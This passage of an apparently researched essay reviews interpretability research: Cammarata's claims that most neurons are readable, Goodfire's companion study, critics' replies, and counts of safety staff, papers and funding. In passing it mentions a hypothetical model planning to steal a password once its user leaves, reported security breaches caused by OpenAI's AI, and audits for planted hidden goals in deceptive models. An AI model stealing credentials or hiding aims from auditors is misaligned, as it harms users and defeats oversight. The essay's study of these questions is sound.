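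An obvious weakness of this idea is that people can connect almost any two things given enough steps. In Gao Yunyi's example, a neuron starts with yellow rapeseed flowers, extends to the dogs that run through the fields, and ends up responding to broccoli. The explanation would be worth little if someone could link flowers to any other object with an equally good story. Researchers could test this by presenting responses from two neurons as if they came from one, and seeing how often people or AI agents still find a sensible chain between them.

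Watching training is a better check, because recursive generalization implies an order in which responses appear. The neuron should respond to "diy" before it responds to "do it yourself", and each new response should start near an old one. Cammarata says he has now watched neurons grow and found this pattern everywhere he has looked. He also retrained the original InceptionV1 design and followed the least readable neurons he could find. These also added new responses near their existing ones, although the deep layers still ended up messy.

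Superposition theory predicts that a network short of neurons will mix unrelated features. To test this, Cammarata's team cut one early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. Signals cannot bypass this layer, so they all had to pass through the ten neurons. According to Gao Yunyi, all ten were still readable, but each covered more. A single neuron for curves and rings replaced the ten curve detectors that the Circuits project had studied for months, and two others handled round shapes.

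This is evidence that a network under pressure can merge similar things instead of packing unlike things together. It is a fairly easy test, though, because lines and curves are common and similar to one another. Superposition should matter most for rare features that have little in common. The toy networks of 2022 may also have mixed features because they had no alternative, since Elhage and colleagues made the features independent of one another and so left nothing to generalise over. Both results could be right, since a real network might merge related features where it can and overlap the rest.

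### Making InceptionV1 readable

When the Circuits team first studied InceptionV1, it could interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer. Cammarata thinks this was because the network's design made the later layers overflow, and that weak tools made the problem look worse. He retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural improvements that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn. He found 99–100% of the retrained network's last-layer neurons easy to interpret, and calls it "the first non-trivial neural network I feel I mostly understand".

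He trained other versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly readable too. One neuron in a small version might cover many kinds of car, while a larger version has separate neurons that detect particular kinds.

The experiment is good evidence that having too few neurons did not make the confusing ones unavoidable. It also suggests that ordinary improvements can make a network easier to read, without the new foundations that MIRI had looked for. But the essay's title goes further than the evidence from InceptionV1, because the network that confused researchers was messy, and Cammarata had to change its design to get a clean one.

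The result also revives Olah's prediction that better networks would be easier to interpret, and Cammarata told a questioner online that he sees this pattern. The best independent test, by Zimmermann and colleagues, had found the newest designs somewhat harder to understand than InceptionV1. Repeating that experiment on Cammarata's retrained network would test his claim fairly, since the participants would have no stake in the answer.

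Some evidence also suggests that neurons are not always the best units to study. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared AlexNet's neurons with the principal components of its activations and found that the components gave more complete and more understandable explanations. Cammarata could reply that AlexNet is an old design with the kind of faults he describes. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) is harder for him to answer, because it used learned features to look for curve detectors missing from the well-known curve neurons, in an early part of the network that was widely considered readable.

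### Counting the jobs of a neuron

Language models matter more for alignment than image networks do, but their neurons had looked much less interpretable. The median neuron in Anthropic's one-layer model had scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and Cammarata's own project at OpenAI had found about 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons interpretable. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, Cammarata estimated that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

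The word "pole" refers to how neurons work in many recent language models. Each neuron computes two weighted sums of its inputs, g and u, and combines them:

activation = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g / (1 + e^(−g))

If g is 2 and u is 3, the activation is about 1.76 × 3 = 5.28. If u is −3, it is about −5.28. If g is −5, SiLU(g) is only about −0.03, so the activation stays close to zero unless u is very large. The neuron then multiplies a fixed direction w by its activation and adds the result to the running list of numbers that later layers use. The neuron's two poles are its strong positive activations, which add w, and its strong negative activations, which subtract it.

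Counting poles makes the result look somewhat cleaner than counting neurons would. A neuron with one job at its positive end and an unrelated job at its negative end counts as two successes. If 90% of poles have one main job and the exceptions are distributed randomly, about 81% of neurons have one main job at each end.

The figure also depends on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that responds more weakly to other voyages and to the steam engines of the period. Someone who examined only its strongest activations would call it a *Titanic* neuron, while someone who included the rest might call it a neuron for sea travel or say it has several functions. Researchers also have to decide whether a neuron that responds to closely related idioms in two languages has one function or two.

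Tools can also make a neuron look less coherent than it is. The *Titanic* neuron seemed to have unrelated functions until the researchers realised it was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". Their tool had missed this because it used only the preceding text. Judging by strong activations, about 97% of the neurons in the small sets Cammarata examined more closely were not arbitrary mixtures. He warns against relying on any single score for cleanliness and says he kept a rough number in the essay because early readers felt lost without one.

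The rise from 1.7% to 90% therefore does not measure a change in neural networks. The older study examined a different model and used a weaker AI to write the explanations. It also measured how well a short explanation of the whole neuron predicted its activations, whereas the new estimate is based on whether each pole has a main job. Even so, different standards seem unlikely to account for the whole gap.

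### What the companion study measured

Goodfire published more systematic evidence on November 10 in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). Cammarata was one of its five authors. The team studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer's neurons are divided into many groups, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them.

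They first tested how much the weak activations matter. Every time the model processed text, they set the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the expert layers to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by 2.9%. Different activations are weak each time, so this does not mean the model could do without 92.2% of its neurons.

This result answers an old objection, that explanations which fit a neuron's strongest activations often fit its weaker ones much less well. That failure matters less if the weaker activations hardly affect the output.

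A 2.9% rise in loss is still not negligible. If doubling the training compute lowers a model's loss by 3%, the pruned model would predict text about as well as one trained with half the compute. That is much less damage than Bushnaq described for SAEs, but pruning is an easier task because it leaves the strong activations unchanged, while an SAE has to rebuild them. Average loss can also hide damage to particular abilities, and one part of the study concerns restoring the model's reasoning after pruning.

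Tigges and colleagues next studied what a neuron's strong activations do. They traced which earlier neurons drive the neuron and which later ones use its output, rather than judging whether the texts that excite it look alike. They grouped activations that work through similar connections into "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for tornadoes. The researchers acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

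Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote a short description of each. Given only the description, a second model could tell text that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison. For a neuron that responds to Colorado, few random passages would be related, and text about Utah would be a harder test. Even with 95% accuracy, most alarms from a monitor would be false if the neuron were rarely active. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in one passage in a thousand, and the second model is wrong about 5% of each kind of passage. In 100,000 passages, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 4,995, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be right.

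In a more demanding test, the researchers removed a neuron and then replaced its strong activations with values that a model had predicted, token by token, from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that the best possible replacement could have repaired. For example, if removing the neuron did 10 units of damage and the best replacement could repair 8, the predicted values would repair 5.84, or 58% of the total. That is a respectable result for a short description, and the test measures an effect on the model's output rather than whether an explanation sounds right. But the result applies to one neuron in an otherwise intact network. If researchers replaced thousands of neurons together, the errors could add up, as they did when Redwood swapped many activations at once.

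The agents could also use a description to write text that activated a neuron more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens, so they had evidently identified something that drives the neuron. But such text, like the strange images produced by feature visualisation, shows how the neuron behaves at the extreme rather than how it usually behaves.

None of these headline figures compares neurons with random directions in the activations, even though researchers studying BERT had found patterns in random directions about as often as in neurons. Tigges and colleagues did make that comparison when they analyzed modes. A random direction mixes many neurons, so if neurons are the natural units, it should have more modes than a single neuron and be harder to describe.

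The pseudonymous writer testingthewaters objected instead that the results depend on the text Goodfire used. An explanation is most valuable when it predicts what a model will do in an unfamiliar situation. The writer therefore suggested testing the descriptions on patterns the model must learn from the prompt, on nonsense, and on malicious prompts. Researchers could then check whether the descriptions reveal more about the model's behaviour than the prompt alone does. This would resemble DeepMind's test of SAEs, which had also looked good until researchers compared them with a simpler method on unfamiliar data.

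### From readable neurons to whole computations

A neuron can have a clear role while the computation it belongs to remains obscure. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that pushes the model towards the word "John" both when a prompt concerns the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it asks who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron's inputs are a strange mixture of computer security and the Bible, but its effect on the output is simple. Knowing that effect does not explain how the model worked out that "John" was the right answer in either case.

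Shone and Dunlap, who did the work in Anthropic's fellowship programme, used the Jacobian lens to express in words what each neuron adds. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. These findings are useful support from outside Goodfire, although the 1% does not include neurons that contribute one concept on one input and an unrelated concept on another.

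They also found that many neurons usually have to be changed before a model gets a fact wrong. These neurons generally represent related concepts, so the fact is spread across them but still readable. Nanda's team had failed to trace how a model looks up an athlete's sport through individual neurons. This finding suggests that the pieces of that lookup may be easier to recognise than the team thought, but it does not show how they combine to pick the right sport.

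The number of activations is also a problem. If a model computed a million neuron activations for a token, removing the weakest 92.2% would leave 78,000. Even if every one had a perfect label, a person would still need to find the few that mattered for a particular decision and work out how they interacted. Cammarata hopes that AI agents will run such experiments on a large scale, which would make the labels useful even if no person read most of them.

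Neurons are also only part of a transformer, and labelling them does not explain why attention heads move the information they do. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, considered the layers of neurons fairly tractable already but expected to need separate methods for attention and for the running list of numbers that connects the layers.

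Superposition is hardest to avoid in that running list. A large language model has many more neurons than the list has dimensions, so the neurons cannot all write to it in completely separate directions. Features may therefore overlap there even if Cammarata is right about every neuron.

A safety researcher might worry most about combinations of neurons. If a model planned to steal a password once its user had gone home, it might use neurons for passwords, working hours and waiting. These neurons are also active in harmless conversations, so someone who read their labels one at a time would see nothing wrong.

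### Objections and replies

The essay drew attention well outside the field, and *MIT Technology Review* asked several researchers about it. According to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford, who had defended interpretability against its critics a year earlier, considered the essay little more than a hunch that does not make the underlying problems any easier. Calling it a hunch was fairer in October than after the companion study came out. His point about the underlying problems still stands, because it is hard to work out how neurons work together whether or not superposition was the right name for the mess inside networks.

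Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Yudkowsky and Soares of MIRI had guessed less than 0.1%. Hilton's estimate is compatible with Cammarata's 90% because they measure different things. A label for every neuron might be only a small step towards the complete explanations ARC wants. But there is no agreed way to measure how much of a model people understand, and Hilton's 0.01% is no more precise than the numbers he criticises.

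Neel Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture much. His team had already assumed in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that networks are partly readable, so finding more readable parts would not give the team a reason to revise its plans. For that, the team would need evidence that the messy remainder was readable too, or that readable neurons helped with a practical task.

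Cammarata accepted part of this criticism. According to the same summary, he thought some people had taken his claims too far, and he did not consider the news a full solution. He also agreed that how much combinations of neurons matter was still an open question. He defended the essay as a source of hope for AI safety researchers, who he thought had little.

If the results hold up on harder text and in comparisons with random directions, his claims should mainly make someone more optimistic that researchers can find the parts of a network and that people can understand them. They provide almost no evidence about deceptive models, which might use readable neurons in ways that nobody has thought to look for.

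### Whether anyone changed course

Cammarata changed his mind the most. He had long been pessimistic about understanding networks in detail, but he now recommends studying neurons directly instead of starting with learned features. He based this change of method on findings about networks, including some that contradicted his own published work.

The essay made the return to neurons much better known, but did not start it. Tigges and colleagues cite several studies from 2024 to 2026 that treated neurons as meaningful units. Shone and Dunlap published their post five weeks after the essay, but may well have begun the project before it. Among the larger groups, neither Nanda's team nor ARC announced a change of agenda in response, though seven weeks is a short time to expect one. Anthropic's interpretability team did announce new priorities in December, but for reasons of urgency that had little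 to do with neurons.

In November, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other leaders had spoken with Goodfire several times. At the time, OpenAI staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches that summer. The talks covered a possible acquisition or partnership, and Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. The breaches gave OpenAI a reason to want better tools before the essay appeared, so the essay cannot have prompted its interest, though Cammarata's optimism may have made Goodfire more attractive.

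Goodfire has a commercial interest in the claim that people can understand neural networks, because it sells that understanding to customers in AI and the life sciences. Anthropic is one of its investors. These interests are more a reason to seek outside replication than to dismiss the results. Replication should be fairly easy, because anyone can download the Qwen models and Goodfire has published an atlas of the neurons it studied.

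On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce as the four outside organisations that would evaluate OpenAI's models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. This made Goodfire's position more complicated, because it would be assessing a company that had considered buying it. OpenAI's rules for the assessments include disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

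## Where researchers and money went, and what else drove the choice

The nine research efforts described so far are a small and unusually visible part of the field. If beliefs about network structure shaped alignment research as a whole, they should also have affected how many people chose each kind of agenda, what they published and what funders paid for. Several people have tried to count these things, but only roughly, and none of the counts includes what the researchers believed.

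### Staff

Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* gives the most detailed estimates of staff by agenda. The review collected more than 3,000 links to papers and posts, nearly all from the year to November 2025. It sorted the relevant ones into about 70 agendas and estimated the number of full-time staff for most agendas.

| Agenda | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|
| Adjusting models through their outputs, mostly in companies' post-training teams | more than 500 "in some sense" |
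| Safeguards that block harmful requests and answers | 100 or more |
| Red-teaming (attacking models to find faults) | 100 or more |
| Monitoring chains of thought | 10–100 |
| Control (getting useful work safely from models that may be hostile) | 5–50 |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | 2–20 |
| Reverse engineering | 100–200 |
| Sparse autoencoders and similar methods | 50–100 |
| Monitoring concepts in activations | 50–100 |
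| Pragmatic interpretability | 30–60 |
| Explanations for algorithms, the approach of ARC | 1–10 |

Adding these ranges together would count some people more than once, because they appear under several agendas. Neel Nanda, for example, is listed under at least five kinds of interpretability. The OpenAI paper on the toxic persona counts as research on both behaviour and internals.

The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry and were not specialists in most of the subjects. They gave pragmatic interpretability and "other interpretability" the same range and the same ten names, including the philosopher David Chalmers and Anthropic's chief executive. After publication, a commenter from the company AE Studio pointed out that the reviewers had listed three of the company's papers under nonexistent titles, though with correct links. Only large differences in the table are informative. Readers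 can safely conclude that more people adjust models' behaviour than reverse engineer them, but not that more people work on sparse autoencoders than on pragmatic interpretability.

Changes over time are harder to measure. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that technical safety research grew from about 300 full-time staff in 2022 to 600 in 2025. This is about 26% a year, close to the 20% that Arb Research suggests. But 600 people for the whole field is hard to reconcile with more than 500 in post-training alone, so the two counts must define safety work differently. An earlier overview, *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why*, gives staff by organisation, such as 7 to 10 at Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety. Such figures can't show how many people moved between agendas inside OpenAI or Anthropic.

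Evaluations, which mostly test behaviour, have become a large agenda. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* estimated that they had more than 100 staff, and a year later the reviewers found so much of this work that they gave it its own main section.

### Papers

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, counted 80 safety papers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind between January 2022 and July 2024. They searched the companies' websites and a preprint server, and put each paper in the single category that fitted best. The largest category was improving human feedback, with 31 papers, followed by mechanistic interpretability with 19, robustness with 10 and safety evaluations with 9.

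The largest category covers both ordinary human feedback and oversight proposals such as debate and amplification, which this account treats as separate agendas. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, whether the total is 17 or 19. Delaney and colleagues credit it with 12 of 17 in one passage but give the total as 19 elsewhere.

Their method leaves out unpublished work, informal posts and most research led from outside the three companies. They found no papers on control, the approach Redwood took up after leaving interpretability. ARC and MIRI do not appear.

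A language model classified all 55,794 papers accepted at the three main machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) from 2019 to mid-2026, using their titles and abstracts. It labeled 2,328 as AI safety. Of these, 657 (28%) were about interpretability, and 621 were about alignment training or scalable oversight. Only 9 were about control, although Arb's reviewers listed 22 outputs on control from a single year. Counting conference papers understates the size of some agendas because their researchers publish mainly in blog posts and reports.

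### Money

No source gives total funding by agenda. Arb's reviewers do not collect funding figures, and companies rarely say how much they spend on a particular safety team. What funders asked for is easier to find.

In 2021 the foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, published its *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment*, which was limited to scenarios in which developers build advanced AI out of large neural networks. That limit would have excluded a search for an entirely different basis for advanced AI, like the search MIRI had just given up.

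Olah, one of the field's strongest believers in readable networks, wrote the section on interpretability and so helped to define what the foundation would fund. He again argued that tests catch only the problems people have thought of, and that auditors who could read a network might catch others.

He acknowledged that people understood little of any network. One success he imagined was discovering that a model does all its social reasoning in 0.1% of its neurons, so that auditors would know where to look for an attempt to mislead them. He also asked for work on polysemantic neurons. An auditor can recognise bias when a "female" neuron excites a "nurse" neuron and suppresses a "doctor" neuron, but can't tell what it means when a neuron for wheels, women and trees excites one for cars, nurses and waterfalls.

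Funders could support this work without being confident that networks were readable. Olah suggested that fully understanding one network might make society much more willing to invest in reverse engineering, so part of the money would go toward finding out whether to spend more. Some grants were small, such as the $70,000 Open Philanthropy gave Nanda for independent research.

Open Philanthropy's next large call for proposals, in 2025, covered 21 research directions, including adversarial testing and theoretical work alongside model transparency. The list alone doesn't show whether interpretability's share rose or fell, because that depends on the amounts awarded in each area. The foundation's judgement matters a great deal outside the companies, since 120 of the conference papers list it as a funder and only 10 list the next most common philanthropic funder.

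### What researchers say when asked

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with 17 specialists between March 2023 and February 2024. When asked which research direction would most reduce existential risk, six favoured mechanistic interpretability, the most common answer, while two spoke against it. Four favoured behavioural evaluations and four favoured governance work.

Researchers supported interpretability for different reasons. Nanda called it "big if true", which is a reason to work on it even if the odds of success are modest. Evan Hubinger thought it was the only way to rule out deception completely. Other methods use an algorithm to search for deception, and Hubinger said that people can barely tell how changing the search's settings affects its chance of finding a deceptive model. A change might greatly raise or lower that chance, but nobody would know which.

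Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, preferred to put more effort into evaluations. She thought they might provide 85% of what was needed, while interpretability could provide all of it, but only after breakthroughs that might not come in time. This objection to interpretability would hold even if networks were readable.

None of the listed questions was about what the interviewees expected to find inside a network. The interviewer chose people partly for variety and partly for availability. Nobody from MIRI took part, so the sample lacked a group of sceptics about readable networks. Seventeen people are also too few to show how popular each view was in the field.

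*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) asked 53 specialists to rate 105 research areas for importance and tractability. The areas it highlights as promising include tests for dangerous capabilities, the study of how abilities emerge as models grow, and oversight of AI agents. Of the two ratings, tractability is more likely to reflect beliefs about structure inside networks, but it combines several judgements. Someone might rate reverse engineering as less tractable because they think networks have no clean parts, the tools are poor, or too few people know how to use them.

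### Reasons other than evidence

Taste is another possible explanation for researchers' choices. In the 1970s the AI researcher Roger Schank called people who wanted elegant, general theories "neats" and those who built whatever worked "scruffies". These labels fit alignment research fairly well, but they do not correspond to beliefs about networks. MIRI and ARC are both neat, but MIRI expected networks to stay opaque, while ARC expects every surprising behaviour to have an explanation. Olah said that aesthetics motivated him more than optimism did. In a passage quoted by Arb Research, Abram Demski, who works on the theory of agents, described research partners drifting apart after "some deep disagreement in matters of taste".

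Researchers' existing skills also keep them in the same line of work. Arb's reviewers describe pragmatic interpretability as applying interpretability skills to concrete safety problems. Having those skills helps to explain why Nanda's team at DeepMind changed its goals but kept studying activations. A team that had spent years designing behavioural tests could have accepted the same evidence about SAEs without changing its goals or methods.

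Researchers outside AI companies usually cannot see the weights of the best models, so they can test those models' behaviour or examine the internals of smaller ones. Delaney and colleagues suggest that interpretability suits universities because improving its methods does not require the largest models. What researchers can test also affects which future systems they prepare for. Two of the specialists in *Big Picture AI Safety* wanted to focus on systems like today's language models, regardless of how likely the first human-level AI was to resemble them, because nobody can run experiments on a design that doesn't exist.

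Interpretability is also easy to publish. A paper about a circuit rarely helps anyone misuse a model, whereas a paper on defences against attackers may show them how to get around the defences. Delaney and colleagues therefore suspect that companies do more robustness research than they publish. Students and academics need papers, which gives them a further reason to choose interpretability. The conference figures are hard to interpret because ease of publication may draw people into the subject and also makes those already in it easier to count.

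Expected timelines can change people's choices even when their beliefs about networks stay the same, as in Cotra's case. They similarly led Anthropic's interpretability team to move towards work that could help within months.

The companies' interests are probably the best explanation for why so many people work on human feedback. Training on feedback makes a chatbot more helpful and less likely to embarrass its maker, so a company would pay for much of this work even if it didn't care about alignment. Debate and amplification don't offer that immediate benefit, and Delaney and colleagues expect companies to favour techniques that are ready to use.

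Commercial incentives explain interpretability research less well. Most customers will not notice it, though it may attract technical staff and eventually help improve models. It could help a company comply with rules that require explainable decisions, but progress might also encourage governments to introduce such rules. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability's prominence may owe more to Anthropic's history and values than to commercial incentives. They inferred the incentives by reasoning about companies in general and did not examine how any company made its decisions. Still, Anthropic's dominance among the papers fits their suggestion, since commercial incentives alone should have produced similar shares at its competitors.

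### Two criticisms from 2023

In February 2023 Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, argued in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* that interpretability researchers judged their work by the wrong standard. He said they picked small problems and appealing examples, relied on intuition to judge explanations, and rarely compared their tools with alternatives. Casper thought tools should be judged by whether engineers could use them to find or fix faults in real systems. One way to test a tool is to plant a fault in a network and see whether people can find it with the tool.

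Olah's team had used planted faults in its auditing game years earlier, but had not published scores that outsiders could compare. Casper also challenged researchers to work out the hidden rules that two small networks had learned. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved both parts within a few months. Their success showed that mechanistic methods can work even when the researcher doesn't already know the answer, but the networks were tiny, so the complaint about small problems still stood.

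Casper's standard has since become more common. Anthropic's 2025 auditing game used a planted goal, and DeepMind's tests of SAEs compared them with simpler tools. Neither group necessarily took the idea from Casper, since Olah's game came first and disappointing results also gave researchers reason to want better tests. A defender of basic science could also reply, as Bau later did, that some discoveries have no immediate engineering use.

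Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a French AI safety researcher, raised a different objection that August in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. He reviewed the ways people hoped interpretability would reduce risk and argued that nearly all were weak or less promising than other work. He thought using interpretability to catch deceptive models was out of reach, and he worried that too many junior researchers were choosing the subject.

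This objection is about usefulness, so finding more readable circuits would not answer it. Hubinger's argument about deception is the most direct reply, because it implies that the alternatives cannot do what interpretability would do. But it shows only that success would be valuable, while Segerie doubted that success was likely. With "big if true", Nanda accepts more of the criticism. If interpretability is unlikely to succeed but would be very valuable if it did, some people should work on it even if most of the proposed uses fail. That is a weaker defence of sending a large share of newcomers into it, which was Segerie's practical concern.

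The auditing results of 2025 and 2026 are some evidence against Segerie's pessimism. Investigators used models' internals to help find hidden aims, but developers had planted those aims and the models were not skilled deceivers.

### Dates of growth and dates of findings

Readers can use the conference figures to compare the field's growth with its main findings. The middle column counts accepted safety papers of every kind.

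| Year | Safety papers | Findings and other events |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 26 | *Zoom In* |
| 2021 | 31 | *Curve Circuits*; Open Philanthropy's call |
| 2022 | 48 | *Toy Models of Superposition*; the GPT-2 small name circuit; ChatGPT |
| 2023 | 101 | *Towards Monosemanticity* |
| 2024 | 370 | *Scaling Monosemanticity* |
| 2025 | 744 | Attribution graphs; disappointing tests of SAEs |

Interpretability overtook adversarial robustness as the largest safety topic in 2023. The Circuits articles and the work of 2022 came early enough to have contributed. The first successes of SAEs came too late, because the last of the three submission deadlines in 2023 was in May and Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* in October.

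Other factors also shaped where researchers and money went. ChatGPT drew many people into AI safety, and good open models gave them something to study. The order of events can rule out some explanations, but it can't show which of the remaining ones is right. Growth can also lead to findings, since more people and money produce more results. Olah called for work on polysemantic neurons a year before *Toy Models of Superposition* appeared.

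Publication dates are also an imperfect guide to when findings changed researchers' plans. Redwood started its interpretability work after seeing unpublished results from Anthropic, so a finding can change plans before it is public. Negative results may take longer to reduce the number of publications, because researchers finish projects they have already started. Arb's reviewers listed 44 outputs on SAEs and similar methods for the year in which DeepMind gave SAEs a lower priority, more than for any other kind of interpretability. But that list includes some papers critical of SAEs, such as the probing study by Kantamneni and colleagues, so a large number of publications does not always mean growing confidence.

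Individual researchers' writing from the time is better evidence of cause. In *Comments on OpenPhil's Interpretability RFP*, Paul Christiano wrote that he was significantly more optimistic about mechanistic interpretability than he had been four years earlier, and he credited Olah with championing it in the meantime. But at ARC, Christiano kept looking for explanations that an algorithm could use and people would not need to understand, rather than joining the effort to make networks readable to people.
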